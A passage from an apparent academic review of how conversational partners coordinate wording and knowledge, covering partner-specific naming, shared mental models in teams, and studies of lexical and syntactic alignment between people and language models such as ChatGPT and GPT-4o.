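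These two studies began a long argument about timing. If people keep track of what they share with each partner, that knowledge might guide them as soon as they hear a word, or only correct them afterwards. Edmundo Kronmüller and Barr found in 2007 that for about the first second, a new name for an old object slowed listeners down whoever said it. Listeners then did better when the new name came from a new speaker, starting at about 0.9 seconds in one experiment and 1.5 in another. When they also had to keep a string of digits in mind, this advantage did not appear until after 2.4 seconds. This suggests that any change of name first confuses listeners, who then remember, with effort, that the new speaker never agreed to the old one.

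Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue*, objected that the 2007 listeners had heard only recordings, and nobody can ground a name with a recording. They reexamined Metzing and Brennan's data, which came from live partners, and found the newcomer's advantage earlier, between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds. A delay that didn't depend on the speaker still came before it.

Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, tried to settle the matter by combining ten experiments. Barr had been on one side of the dispute, but the pair obtained the original data from researchers on both sides and analysed them together. They found three effects:

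- A familiar name helps listeners more when the person who introduced it says it again, and this extra benefit appears from the earliest moments.
- A new name is less disruptive from a new speaker, but this effect appears late, well after listeners have begun to react to the change of name.
- Much of the influence of an agreed name has nothing to do with who is speaking.

The first effect is probably real but small, and it had not appeared in most of the individual experiments, including Metzing and Brennan's. Of the ten experiments, only seven could test the second effect and eight the third. The results support the idea that people associate names with particular partners. They don't support a strong version of Clark's account, in which listeners consider only what they and the speaker have in common.

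### Learning a partner's meanings

People treat a name as specific to one partner, yet much of what they learn carries over to others. Hawkins, Franke, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *From Partners to Populations*, offer a mathematical model in which both findings follow from one kind of learning. In the model, each person starts with expectations about what words mean in the community and treats each new partner's usage as a variation on them. As they hear the partner speak, they revise their beliefs about that partner and, more cautiously, about the community.

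Let Θ stand for the community's usual meanings, φₖ for the meanings that partner *k* uses, and Dₖ for everything partner *k* has said and done so far. By Bayes' rule, the person's beliefs after hearing several partners are

P(Θ, φ₁, …, φₙ | D) ∝ P(Θ) × ∏ₖ P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Dₖ | φₖ)

The first term is what the person believed about the community beforehand. For each partner, the second term is how likely those meanings are in such a community, and the third is how well they fit what that partner has said.

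A small example shows how this works for one partner. Suppose a director keeps mentioning "the monk", and the matcher thinks it equally likely that this means figure A or figure B. Each time, he adds some clue, such as which way the monk is leaning. He would give a clue like that with probability 0.9 if he meant A, and 0.3 if he meant B. After the first use, the matcher's belief that "the monk" means A is

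(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

After a second use with an equally good clue, it is

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.9

Each use triples the odds in favour of A, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. After two uses, the director hardly needs the clues and can just say "the monk".

When a second director also says "the monk", how strongly the matcher should expect it to mean A depends on how alike people are. Suppose she assumes that each person has an 80% chance of using the word in the community's usual way, and at first had no idea what that was. Her belief of 0.9 that the first director means A then gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 that A is the usual meaning. The probability that the second director means A is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64, well below the 0.9 for her old partner. If the second director gives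 her two clues of the same kind, she will expect A from a third director with a probability of about 0.73. Her expectation for the second director would have been 0.9 if she had assumed that everybody uses words identically, and 0.5 if she had assumed that people have nothing in common.

The same uncertainty explains why descriptions get shorter. A director who isn't sure that "the monk" will work can add "kneeling" and "facing left", hoping that at least one of them will. Extra words take effort, so the director drops them as confidence grows and adds them again when the partner changes. Hawkins and colleagues found this pattern in groups of four people who took turns playing with each other. Descriptions became longer again with each new partner, but by less each time, as a name that had worked with one person seemed more likely to work with the next. The fit shows that this kind of learning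 would produce what people do, but not that people carry out anything like these calculations.

### Whether people need to track what a partner knows

Pickering and Garrod can accept nearly all of this, since they deny only that ordinary conversation requires such tracking. Several of the best-known results fit either account, because priming would also make people reuse a name they have just heard, keep saying "the sportscar" when they no longer need to, and settle on a short routine phrase for each tangram.

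Other results show that exposure to words isn't enough, but they don't show that anybody keeps track of what a partner knows. Overhearers heard every word the matchers heard and still did worse, and speakers shortened their descriptions more when someone could reply. But a matcher who can ask "Putting a shoe on?" will get a description that works for her whatever the director believes about her, because he only has to answer the question.

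Changing the partner is a better test because the words, and how recently the listener heard them, can stay the same. If priming only made "the shiny cylinder" easier to retrieve, it shouldn't matter who then says "the silver pipe". It does matter, so listeners must store something about who used which name. They might store a record of what the two of them have agreed, or an ordinary association in memory, where a familiar voice brings back the names that came with it. William Horton and Daniel Slaten found support for the second possibility in 2012. Their listeners heard only recorded speakers, who couldn't have agreed to anything, and still found a figure sooner when the voice that had first described it described it again.

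In 2007, Hadas Shintel and Keysar made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of mutual knowledge from that of the listener's own knowledge. In one experiment, listeners watched a video in which a speaker named some objects. Half watched it with the speaker, who therefore knew that they had heard the names, and half watched it alone. Both groups had the same information, but it was mutual only for those who watched with the speaker, which is the comparison that *Unconfounding Common Ground* recommends. Listeners were slower when the speaker later used different names, and the delay was about the same in both groups. They apparently expected the speaker to be consistent whether or not the speaker knew what they had heard. A second experiment, in which half the listeners had played the game with the speaker instead of watching, gave the same result.

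This is evidence against the need for mutual knowledge, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and these experiments measured only listeners. Speakers, who must choose a name before they get any reaction, may depend more on what they think a partner knows. Live interaction may matter too. When Sarah Brown-Schmidt had people work with two speakers in person, a familiar name helped more if the speaker who had introduced it said it again. That extra benefit disappeared when she played edited recordings of the same instructions to new listeners. Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, still describe the role of common ground in moment-to-moment understanding as controversial.

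The human evidence best supports a position between the two accounts. People remember names together with the partners who use them, and they rely on each other's questions and acknowledgements to find out when a name has failed. Neither requires the nested beliefs about each other's beliefs that a strict definition of common ground calls for. The model by Hawkins and colleagues shows how much two partners can coordinate without such beliefs, since its learner needs only a separate estimate of what each partner means by a word. Making that estimate takes more than priming, because the learner has to identify its current partner and retain what that partner said before.

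## Shared mental models in human teams

Two people who agree on what to call something may still fail to predict each other's actions. The matcher in Hawkins and colleagues' model only has to work out what her partner means by "the monk", but a surgical nurse or co-pilot has to predict what a colleague will do next, often with no time to ask. Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed shared mental models to explain how expert teams do this.

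### Knowledge of the task and of the team

In a 1993 chapter with Sharolyn Converse, they argued that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four mental models. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, describe them as follows:

- The equipment model covers the tools and technology the team uses.
- The task model covers procedures, strategies and the conditions the team may meet.
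- The team interaction model covers who is responsible for what, and how members work together.
- The team model covers what each member knows and is good or bad at.

Suppose a nurse is assisting at an operation. She knows from her task model that the surgeon will probably need a clamp after the next cut, and from her team model that this surgeon stops talking when a step is difficult. When the surgeon goes quiet, she holds out the clamp. The surgeon, who expects this, reaches for it without looking up. If the nurse guesses wrong, or the surgeon doesn't expect the clamp, one of them has to stop and say something.

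The theory therefore predicts that shared models help most when work is urgent or unpredictable and team members have little chance to talk. Colleagues who can talk freely can sort out most misunderstandings as they arise.

Most researchers have since merged the four models into two, one of the task (including equipment) and one of the team (including interaction). Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) object in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* that this combines different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how colleagues prefer to communicate, for example, is different from knowing which of them is the expert on pumps. Van Rensburg and colleagues keep the four models and add a fifth, which covers when things have to happen.

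### Two people who agree and are both wrong

Researchers usually try to measure both what a person knows and how that knowledge is organised. In paired comparison, they first study the job and list its most important concepts. Each team member then independently rates how closely every pair of concepts is related. The researchers compare members' ratings with each other to score similarity, and with the ratings of one or more experts to score accuracy.

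In a hypothetical study, Ana and Ben look after the entrance and the café of a museum. A researcher gives them four concepts: rain, school groups, a queue at the door, and a crowded café. They rate each of the six possible pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The head of visitor services, who has watched the building for years, rates the same pairs and serves as the expert.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Expert |
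|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and school groups | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rain and a queue at the door | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Rain and a crowded café | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| School groups and a queue at the door | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| School groups and a crowded café | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| A queue at the door and a crowded café | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One way to compare two sets of ratings, *a* and *b*, is their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites:

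r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the averages. In this example, each person's ratings average 3.5, and the squared differences from that average add up to 29.5. The bottom of the fraction is therefore always 29.5, and the correlations are

- Ana and Ben: 27.5 / 29.5 = 0.93
- Ana and the expert: −11.5 / 29.5 = −0.39
- Ben and the expert: −16.5 / 29.5 = −0.56

Ana and Ben score 0.93 for similarity and −0.47 for accuracy, the average of the last two figures. They both believe that school groups fill the café and rain causes queues, while the expert knows that school groups cause queues and rain fills the café. When three school buses arrive, they coordinate perfectly without speaking, but both go to the café and leave nobody at the door. If they had disagreed, one of them might have gone to the door.

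Mathieu and his colleagues used this kind of correlation in their studies of teams, according to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*. Other researchers use Pathfinder, a program that turns the ratings into a network of links. In its usual form, it drops the direct link between two concepts if a chain of stronger links connects them. This leaves Ana and Ben with the same three links: rain to queue, queue to café, and café to school groups. The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number of distinct links across both. Ana and Ben score 3/3, or 1. The expert's network also has three links but shares only queue to café with theirs, so each of them scores 1/5, or 0.2, for accuracy.

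Both methods depend on the concepts the researcher chose. If the museum's real problem is a broken ticket machine, the table won't show whether Ana and Ben know about it. "Accuracy" means only agreement with the chosen experts, who may disagree with each other.

### A flight simulator and a jungle circuit

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC combat simulation. Each student separately rated how task concepts were related to each other, and how team concepts were related to each other. The scale ran from −4 (a high degree of one concept requires a low degree of the other) to 4 (a high degree of one requires a high degree of the other).

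Pairs with more similar models, whether of the task or of the team, later worked together better and performed better. "Team process", which covers coordination, cooperation and communication, accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance, leaving no significant direct connection. This fits well with the theory that similar models help people by letting them coordinate.

However, Mathieu and colleagues measured how similar the students' models were and did not assign pairs to have similar or different ones, so the path from models to process to performance is correlational. Two students who had both played many flight games, for example, might have similar models and fly well because of that experience. In a similar laboratory study that Mathieu led in 2005, similarity in models of the task was again associated with better process and performance, but similarity in models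 of the team was not.

Lim and Klein applied the method outside the laboratory, to 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army. Each team had a sergeant and seven or eight new conscripts, and the army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated all 91 pairs of 14 statements about equipment and procedures, such as "Team members conduct routine maintenance of their equipment and weapons in the field". The soldiers did the same for 14 statements about teamwork, such as "Team members trust each other". Three captains served as the experts. Three weeks later, the teams went through a jungle circuit of tasks that included laying an ambush, securing a road junction and evacuating the injured. Assessors rated how efficiently and how well the teams did each task.

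| | Correlation with the team's performance |
|---|---|
| Similarity of task models | 0.29 |
| Similarity of team models | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of task models | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of team models | 0.23 |

After allowing for differences between battalions, the similarity and accuracy of the task models together accounted for 19% of the variation in performance, and those of the team models accounted for 10%.

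Lim and Klein expected similarity to help more in teams with accurate models, since teams like Ana and Ben's gain nothing from agreeing. They found no sign of this, though 71 teams may be too few to detect it. Mathieu's 2005 study did find this effect for team models. Similarity and accuracy scores are also hard to separate, because soldiers who all agree with the captains must agree with each other. In Lim and Klein's sample, teams with more similar models usually had more accurate ones too (correlations of 0.57 for task models and 0.53 for team models).

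The soldiers' networks shared on average only about 20% of their links, even though the soldiers had trained together for ten weeks. The captains' models of the task had a similarity score of 0.71, and their models of teamwork 0.59. The soldiers' overlap may come from the training programme, which was the same for every team, rather than from working as a team. A version of the pseudo-pair baseline that compares soldiers from different teams could separate the effect of training from that of teamwork.

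Unlike Mathieu and colleagues, Lim and Klein found a direct link between the similarity of team members' mental models and team performance. They suggest that soldiers under fire have little time to talk, so shared models matter more. But they didn't measure how well the soldiers coordinated, so team process may have mediated the link, as it did in Mathieu and colleagues' study.

### How strong the link is

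A 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, averaged the results of 65 studies of 3,738 teams, giving larger studies more weight. It covered "team cognition", which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory (a team's division of knowledge together with its members' knowledge of who knows what). After correction for imperfect measures, team cognition had a correlation of 0.43 with team process and 0.38 with performance. The second correlation means that team cognition accounted for about 14% of the variation in team performance.

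Members of teams with good shared knowledge may also like each other more, so DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus checked whether team cognition predicted performance beyond the effects of cohesion and team process. Cohesion and team process together accounted for 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

The link with performance was weaker for shared mental models alone (0.32). Similarity (0.30) and accuracy (0.34) predicted performance about equally well. Cannon-Bowers and Salas developed the idea for teams that act together under time pressure, such as military crews, yet shared models predicted performance less well in these teams (0.25) than in decision-making teams (0.40). The link was strongest in project teams (0.52), but that figure comes from only three studies.

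The link between team cognition and performance was also stronger when an assessor rated performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure, such as the number of targets destroyed (0.31). An assessor who sees a team working smoothly may rate it higher for that reason alone, but the number of targets destroyed may depend partly on luck.

In 2017 Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues updated the analysis under the same title, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, and nearly doubled the number of studies, to 128. The correlations were almost unchanged, at 0.38 with process and 0.35 with performance. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the update includes all the earlier studies and shares its authors with the first analysis.

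Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, used 107 studies to ask which teams benefit most from team cognition. They reasoned that it should matter most when a team has no other means of coordinating. A team with a strong leader, for example, can work with less shared understanding because the leader will settle disagreements. Similarly, people who rarely meet should need more shared understanding because they have fewer chances to notice and correct a mistake.

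| Kind of team | Correlation of team cognition with performance | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Clear leader | 0.28 | 13 |
| No clear leader | 0.35 | 74 |
| Depends little on people outside the team | 0.32 | 66 |
| Depends heavily on people outside the team | 0.41 | 17 |
| Works mostly at the same time | 0.36 | 70 |
| Works mostly at different times | 0.22 | 6 |
| In one place | 0.35 | 62 |
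| In one place, but communicates through technology | 0.23 | 10 |
| In different places | 0.27 | 3 |

The prediction held for leadership and for dependence on outsiders, though neither result was clear once Niler and colleagues adjusted for how each study had measured team cognition. It failed for teams that seldom meet. The link between team cognition and performance was weaker when members worked at different times or in different places, and these differences remained after the same adjustment. Perhaps correct expectations are less useful to someone who can't see what a colleague has already done. The evidence is thin, however, with only three results for fully dispersed teams, and teams that work in different places often work at different times too. The weaker link means that how well members of dispersed teams understand each other is a poorer guide to how well they perform, not that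 they understand each other less.

### How far the result depends on the measure

Paired comparison takes a long time, especially with 91 pairs. Researchers also ask people to sort cards into piles or arrange concepts on a map. The quickest method is a questionnaire, in which members rate how much they agree with statements about their task or team. A questionnaire can record what people believe, but not how they connect concepts.

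The choice of measurement method matters a great deal for one of the two main findings, the link between similarity and team process. In their other 2010 meta-analysis, which covered 23 studies of how similar members' models were, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared the results obtained with different methods. The correlation between similarity and team process was 0.31 when researchers used Pathfinder, 0.17 when they used card sorting or concept maps, and 0.05 when they used methods that ignored how knowledge was organised. The correlation between similarity and performance was almost the same across these methods, at 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32 respectively.

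DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the organisation of a team's knowledge predicts how its members work together, and that both organisation and content predict how well they perform. They warn against fine comparisons between methods, since the Pathfinder figure for process comes from three studies with 116 teams. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the theory that similar models help a team by improving coordination, as in the flight simulator. If the theory is right, a measure unrelated to coordination shouldn't predict performance just as well. A questionnaire may be measuring something else, such as the confidence of a team that knows it is doing well.

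Some questionnaires ask team members directly whether they share an understanding. Van Rensburg and colleagues, who developed a 20-item questionnaire of this kind, distinguish perceived sharedness from actual sharedness. They argue that both matter, because people who don't realise that they agree can't make use of their agreement. They cite earlier research in which actual sharedness was associated with better performance, and perceived sharedness with a team's "viability", its capacity to keep working together. They also acknowledge the risk that members are mistaken. The two maze players, for example, would have reported an excellent shared understanding until they discovered that they meant different things by "two along".

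Most of the evidence is also correlational. In their larger meta-analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus sorted 57 results on team cognition and performance by study design. Twenty came from experiments and 37 did not, and the average correlations were almost the same (0.35 and 0.36). But the experiments did not necessarily manipulate how similar team members' models were. The researchers may have varied something else, such as stress or training, then measured the models and correlated them with performance. A result obtained that way leaves the same doubts about cause as any other correlation.

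Lim and Klein measured the soldiers' mental models before their teams performed, so success in that performance can't have made the soldiers think alike, though earlier success might have. None of the meta-analyses separates out studies that measured the same teams' models several times, so they provide little evidence about how those models develop.

### What makes models more alike

Team researchers generally believe that working together leads people to expect certain things of each other, and that those expectations then shape how they work. The best way to find out what builds shared models is therefore to change how teams prepare and see whether their models change.

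In 2000, Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu ran an experiment with 79 teams of three students in a tank simulation. Teams had a briefing from their leader, training in how to work together, both, or neither. The briefing and the training each affected the students' mental models, which in turn predicted how well the teams communicated and performed. The models mattered more when teams faced an unfamiliar battlefield than when they faced the one they had practised on. This is better evidence than a correlation alone because the researchers controlled which teams had the briefing and the training, but a good briefing may also have helped in some other way, such as by giving the team a better plan.

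Talking before the task starts seems to help as well. In 1999, Renée Stout and colleagues found that pairs who planned better had more similar mental models and communicated more efficiently when the workload rose. According to the theory, expert teams can manage without talking at critical moments, and this result suggests that they may be relying on what they discussed earlier.

Teams can also correct themselves. *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback* (2000) reports two experiments with command and control teams. In one, members of some teams could monitor each other's performance, and in the other, some teams could use "team self-correction", in which members review together how they have worked. Both improved performance, but monitoring improved it more. Comments made during the work may be easier to act on than those made in a debriefing. Better performance does not by itself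 show that members' mental models had become more alike.

In cross-training, team members learn about each other's jobs, through anything from a short description to a turn at doing them. Marks and colleagues reported in 2002 that cross-training gave members more similar models of how the team should work together, which is the kind of knowledge a fighter pilot needs about the navigator's job.

Time spent together is the least well understood influence. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Barbara Kanki and Clayton Foushee, in which a history of flying together contributed to how well aircrews communicated. Among the teams that Niler and colleagues examined, the link between team cognition and performance was about as strong after a few hours together (0.31) as after years (0.30). This suggests that shared knowledge is useful from the first day and remains useful as teams gain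 experience, though it doesn't show whether teams that had been together longer shared more.

### Knowing who knows what

Much of the point of having a team is that its members don't all have to know the same things. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in 1987 that people who are close divide up what they need to remember, an arrangement he called transactive memory. In a couple, for example, one partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of the car, so each only has to remember to ask the other.

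Richard Moreland and his colleagues applied the idea to work groups in the 1990s. They taught students to assemble transistor radios, either individually or in the groups they would later work in. The groups that trained together did better. Everyone learned the same task, but only those who trained together could find out who was good at which part.

Researchers usually look for three signs of transactive memory: members know different things, they trust each other's knowledge, and they can combine it smoothly. For example, a design team would score well if one person handled hardware problems, another handled the user interface, and both sent each problem to the right person.

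The meta-analyses seemed at first to favour transactive memory and then changed their verdict on performance.

| | Shared mental models | Transactive memory |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with process, 2010 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with process, 2017 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with performance, 2010 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with performance, 2017 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that a shared view of the problem matters more now because the teams researchers study are more specialised and spread out, but they did not test this explanation. Both rankings may also be unreliable. Many studies measure transactive memory with a questionnaire about what members believe, while studies of shared mental models more often examine how knowledge is organised. A difference between the two theories may therefore come partly from how researchers measure each construct. The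 fairest comparison would measure both in the same teams, but only four of the 65 studies in the 2010 analysis did so.

The theories also overlap. "Ask Maria about the radar" works only if the others agree that Maria is the one to ask, and the team model that Cannon-Bowers and her colleagues described in 1993 already included knowledge of who is good at what. The theories differ mainly in how much else they hold that members need in common. Knowing whom to ask may be enough for a design team with a month to finish, but it is of little use to the nurse and the surgeon, who have seconds to respond.

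### Interaction as what a team shares

Nancy Cooke and her colleagues question an assumption behind both theories, that a team's cognition consists of what is in its members' minds. In their theory of interactive team cognition, which they set out in full in 2013, team cognition is an activity, to be studied by observing how members talk and act toward each other while they work.

Much of this theory comes from studies of three-person teams who flew a simulated unmanned aircraft on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. A pilot flew the aircraft, a planner set the route, and a photographer operated the camera. To get a good picture, the planner had to pass on the restrictions for the target, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to report when the picture was good enough to move on. A researcher can measure when each of these messages arrives,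 how regular the pattern is, and how quickly the team recovers from an interruption. These measures don't require anyone to rate pairs of concepts, and they would work with any partner whose messages can be recorded, including an AI agent.

Studying a team's patterns of interaction has an advantage when circumstances change quickly. A mental model measured earlier may be out of date by the time the team needs it, whereas current interactions show how the team is coping now. This approach also doesn't require members to think alike, only to get the right information to the right person in time. Defenders of shared mental models can reply that the planner has to know what the pilot needs before sending it, so coordination still depends on knowledge. The original question was also how teams coordinate without speaking, when there are fewer messages to record.

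In 2010 Jamie Gorman, Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen tested the training that each approach recommends. They cross-trained some aircraft teams to build shared knowledge. For others, they disrupted the usual ways of passing information during practice, so that members had to find new ones. A third set learned a standard procedure. All the teams then flew missions that included three tests of how well they adapted to something new. The teams that had practised with disruptions did best in two tests. The cross-trained teams had gained more shared knowledge of teamwork and had the highest average score in the third. The teams that had learned the standard procedure adapted least well.

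## How people and language models adjust their wording to each other

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people interacting with other people. When one partner is a computer, the person may act differently because of what they believe about it or because of how it behaves. Psychologists could study the effect of these beliefs long before language models existed, by telling people that their partner was a computer.

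### Copying a supposed computer

Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, distinguish three reasons why someone who normally says "couch" might say "sofa" after her partner does. The word may be easier to retrieve after she has heard it, an effect called priming that is central to interactive alignment theory. She may choose it because a partner who says "sofa" evidently knows that word and might not know "couch". Or she may copy him to be liked. Priming should work the same way with any partner, but the other two reasons depend on what she thinks of him.

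In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) report five experiments in which they told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer. The two took turns naming pictures and finding the picture the other had named. The partner's responses were all scripted. Participants tended to reuse the partner's words in both typed and spoken conversation. They did so more with a "computer" than with a "person", and more with a computer presented as less capable than with one presented as more capable. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review this work and point out that the "basic" and "advanced" systems behaved identically. In a related 2006 study, the difference between the two systems was in a start-up screen.

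Priming alone can't explain these differences, because the partner's words were the same. A wish to be liked is also a poor explanation, since few people would try hardest to please the least impressive computer. The results make most sense if people reuse a partner's words partly to make sure they are understood. However, participants also copied supposed humans, so priming could still account for much of the copying.

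People seem to copy a partner's wording more when they believe the partner has limited ability, whether or not it is a machine. In a 2021 experiment that Wu and Cai describe, Mandarin speakers copied a supposed child or non-native adult more than a supposed native adult, although all three were recordings. Native English speakers have also adopted "the chair that can go back and forth" when a non-native partner had trouble with "rocking chair". Such beliefs may affect grammar less. In spoken dialogue, people have copied the sentence structures of human and computer partners to a similar degree, regardless of how human the computer's voice sounded.

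People can also learn from experience how much a partner understands. In *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023) had students order supplies for a company through a simulated agent. In each of six rounds, the agent named eight items, and the student picked them out of a catalogue and then typed names for them. Where an item had two acceptable names, the agent always used the less common one, such as "sofa". The researchers varied what happened when a student typed "couch" instead. A control group named the pictures without seeing the agent's names. Each group had 30 students.

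| How the agent responded to the more common name | How often students used the agent's name |
|---|---|
| Never understood it | 76.4% |
| Understood it half the time, at random | 72.2% |
| Always understood it | 66.5% |
| Control group | 21.7% |

Among the three groups that had seen the agent's names, only the difference between "never" and "always" was statistically reliable. The students copied the agent from the start and did not copy it more as the rounds went on.

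Seeing the agent's names raised students' use of them by about 45 percentage points, and use rose only 10 points more when the agent understood no other names. Ostrand and colleagues conclude that the students' existing belief that such agents understand little mattered far more than what this agent did. But the experiment had no human partner for comparison, so the 45 points include whatever copying students would also have done with a person. Ostrand and colleagues argue that priming is unlikely to explain the result, because students saw about seven other pictures between reading a name and using it, and because priming should have been equally strong in all three groups. The second reason shows only that feedback added something to priming, not what caused the first 45 points.

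### When the partner is a language model

People in the older experiments assumed that the computers were limited. Wu and Cai argue that people can be expected to copy language models less than they copied those computers, because few people now think language models use language poorly. Two 2025 studies in their review give this some support. In one, people copied a human partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial. In the other, people typed descriptions for a partner labelled as a human or a computer. The computer label made them add more unnecessary detail, such as "the blue square" when there was only one square, but in only one of the three experiments. They copied the partner's own use of such detail equally under both labels.

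In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) varied whether a partner was labelled as a person or an AI independently of which it was. In their game, two players each type a word at the same time, see both words, and try again until they type the same one. Neither may repeat any word already used. Twenty people in the UK each played 16 games, half with another person and half with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. In half the games with each type of partner, the screen gave the wrong label.

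The researchers kept 89 games with a person and 139 with GPT-4o after removing unusable ones. Players agreed on a word within the 16-round limit about equally often (78% with a person and 72% with GPT-4o), but took longer with GPT-4o (8.4 rounds on average, against 6.4). The label made no detectable difference.

In one game, the person began with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar". Each then chose a word closer to the other's, the person "stairs" and GPT-4o "rays", so their words still didn't match. They both chose "door" in the seventh round. Across all games, people chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moves further toward its partner's word than a person would, and that people therefore learn to stay close to their own last word and let GPT-4o adjust.

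That would be a real adjustment to a model's behaviour, but the evidence for it is limited. The statistical tests treated games as independent observations although each person played many, which overstates the certainty of the results. GPT-4o may also have associated words differently from the players, which would slow them down without any change of strategy. Because the rules forbid repetition, the game measures how well players anticipate each other, so the result doesn't contradict Branigan and colleagues' finding that labels affect copying. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that mixed pairs also had trouble in a tangram game, which rewards reusing names (see "Naming games between people and AI models").

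*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) found that when people wrote stories with a model, each of their contributions was closer in meaning to their own previous contribution than to the model's. The difference was very small, though, and what people say in ordinary conversation also resembles their own earlier remarks more than their partner's.

Language learners have more reason to copy their partner's wording, since they can pick up useful phrases from a fluent partner. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied 78 university students of German in Belgium and the United States. Each student looked for differences between pictures of a haunted house, once with a classmate and once with a voice AI built on OpenAI's gpt-realtime model, which worked from written descriptions of the pictures.

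Students took 66.5 turns on average and spoke for 48% of the time with a classmate, compared with 22.2 turns and 37% of the time with the AI. The AI talked more than a classmate did, even though the researchers had told it to keep its turns to one or two sentences.

The AI introduced more than twice as many new words as a classmate did (80 compared with 36). Students adopted 9% of the AI's new words and 16% of a classmate's. After the researchers adjusted for how much each side had said, having an AI as a partner made no reliable difference to vocabulary.

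The result for grammar was clearer. The researchers looked for short patterns that require the right German ending, such as "einen Teppich" (a carpet, as the object of a verb), and counted how often a student first used one soon after the partner had. When they looked only at the partner's 15 most recent patterns, so that the AI and the classmate had provided the same amount of material, students reused 5.2 from the AI and 3.2 from a classmate. The difference remained after they adjusted for how much students and partners had said. Scheinberg and colleagues attribute it to the AI's complete, well-formed sentences, which are easier to reuse than a classmate's fragments and restarts.

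They call this syntactic priming, but each pattern included a particular noun, so a student who repeats "einen Teppich" may just be repeating a phrase. The participants in the cowboy experiment, by contrast, reused a sentence form with a different verb. The human partner was also a fellow learner. Wu and Cai report that in typed conversation, learners copy native speakers more than non-native ones, so the students may have been responding to the AI's fluent German rather than to the fact that it was an AI. Including a native German speaker as a third partner would have helped to separate these explanations.

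### Who adapts more in real conversations

In all these experiments, researchers chose the task. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) examined conversations that people had with ChatGPT for their own purposes. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from users who agreed to share them. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and measured how far each side adapted to the other.

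For a given kind of word, such as negations ("no", "not"), the score is

P(reply contains it, given that the message before it does) − P(reply contains it)

If 40% of someone's replies contain a negation, but 50% of their replies to messages with a negation do, the score is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. A score of zero means that the partner's choice made no difference. Each side gets its own score, so the scores can show which side adapts more.

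Blevins scored nine kinds of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which people mostly choose without thinking. A second score covered common nouns that have synonyms. For comparison, Blevins used two collections of English conversations between people.

| | Function words (average) | Negations | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT adapting to users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
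| Users adapting to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

In English, ChatGPT adapted about twice as much as its users in function words and three times as much in nouns. It also adapted more than its users in all the other languages studied. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, except that they picked up its negations more. This fits Wu and Cai's prediction that people's tendency to copy computers more than they copy each other should fade. Blevins suggests that once a program writes coherently, people adapt to it out of largely unconscious habit.

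Long messages contain more of every kind of word, so the score can rise simply because long questions get long answers. Nouns also depend on the topic, and a reply to a question about a recipe will probably contain "recipe". Answering questions does not by itself explain ChatGPT's high score for nouns, because people giving technical help scored no higher than those asking for it. But ChatGPT's replies were usually much longer than a line in a support chat and had more room to repeat a topic word. The everyday dialogues are also a questionable standard, because language learners wrote them. All the WildChat conversations in the study used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

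Neither side consistently adapted more as conversations went on. Another 2026 analysis, of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, found that users' pronoun use became more like the model's over time. Both findings can be true, because someone who adapts by the same small amount at every turn may still end up sounding more like their partner.

### How a model copies without learning

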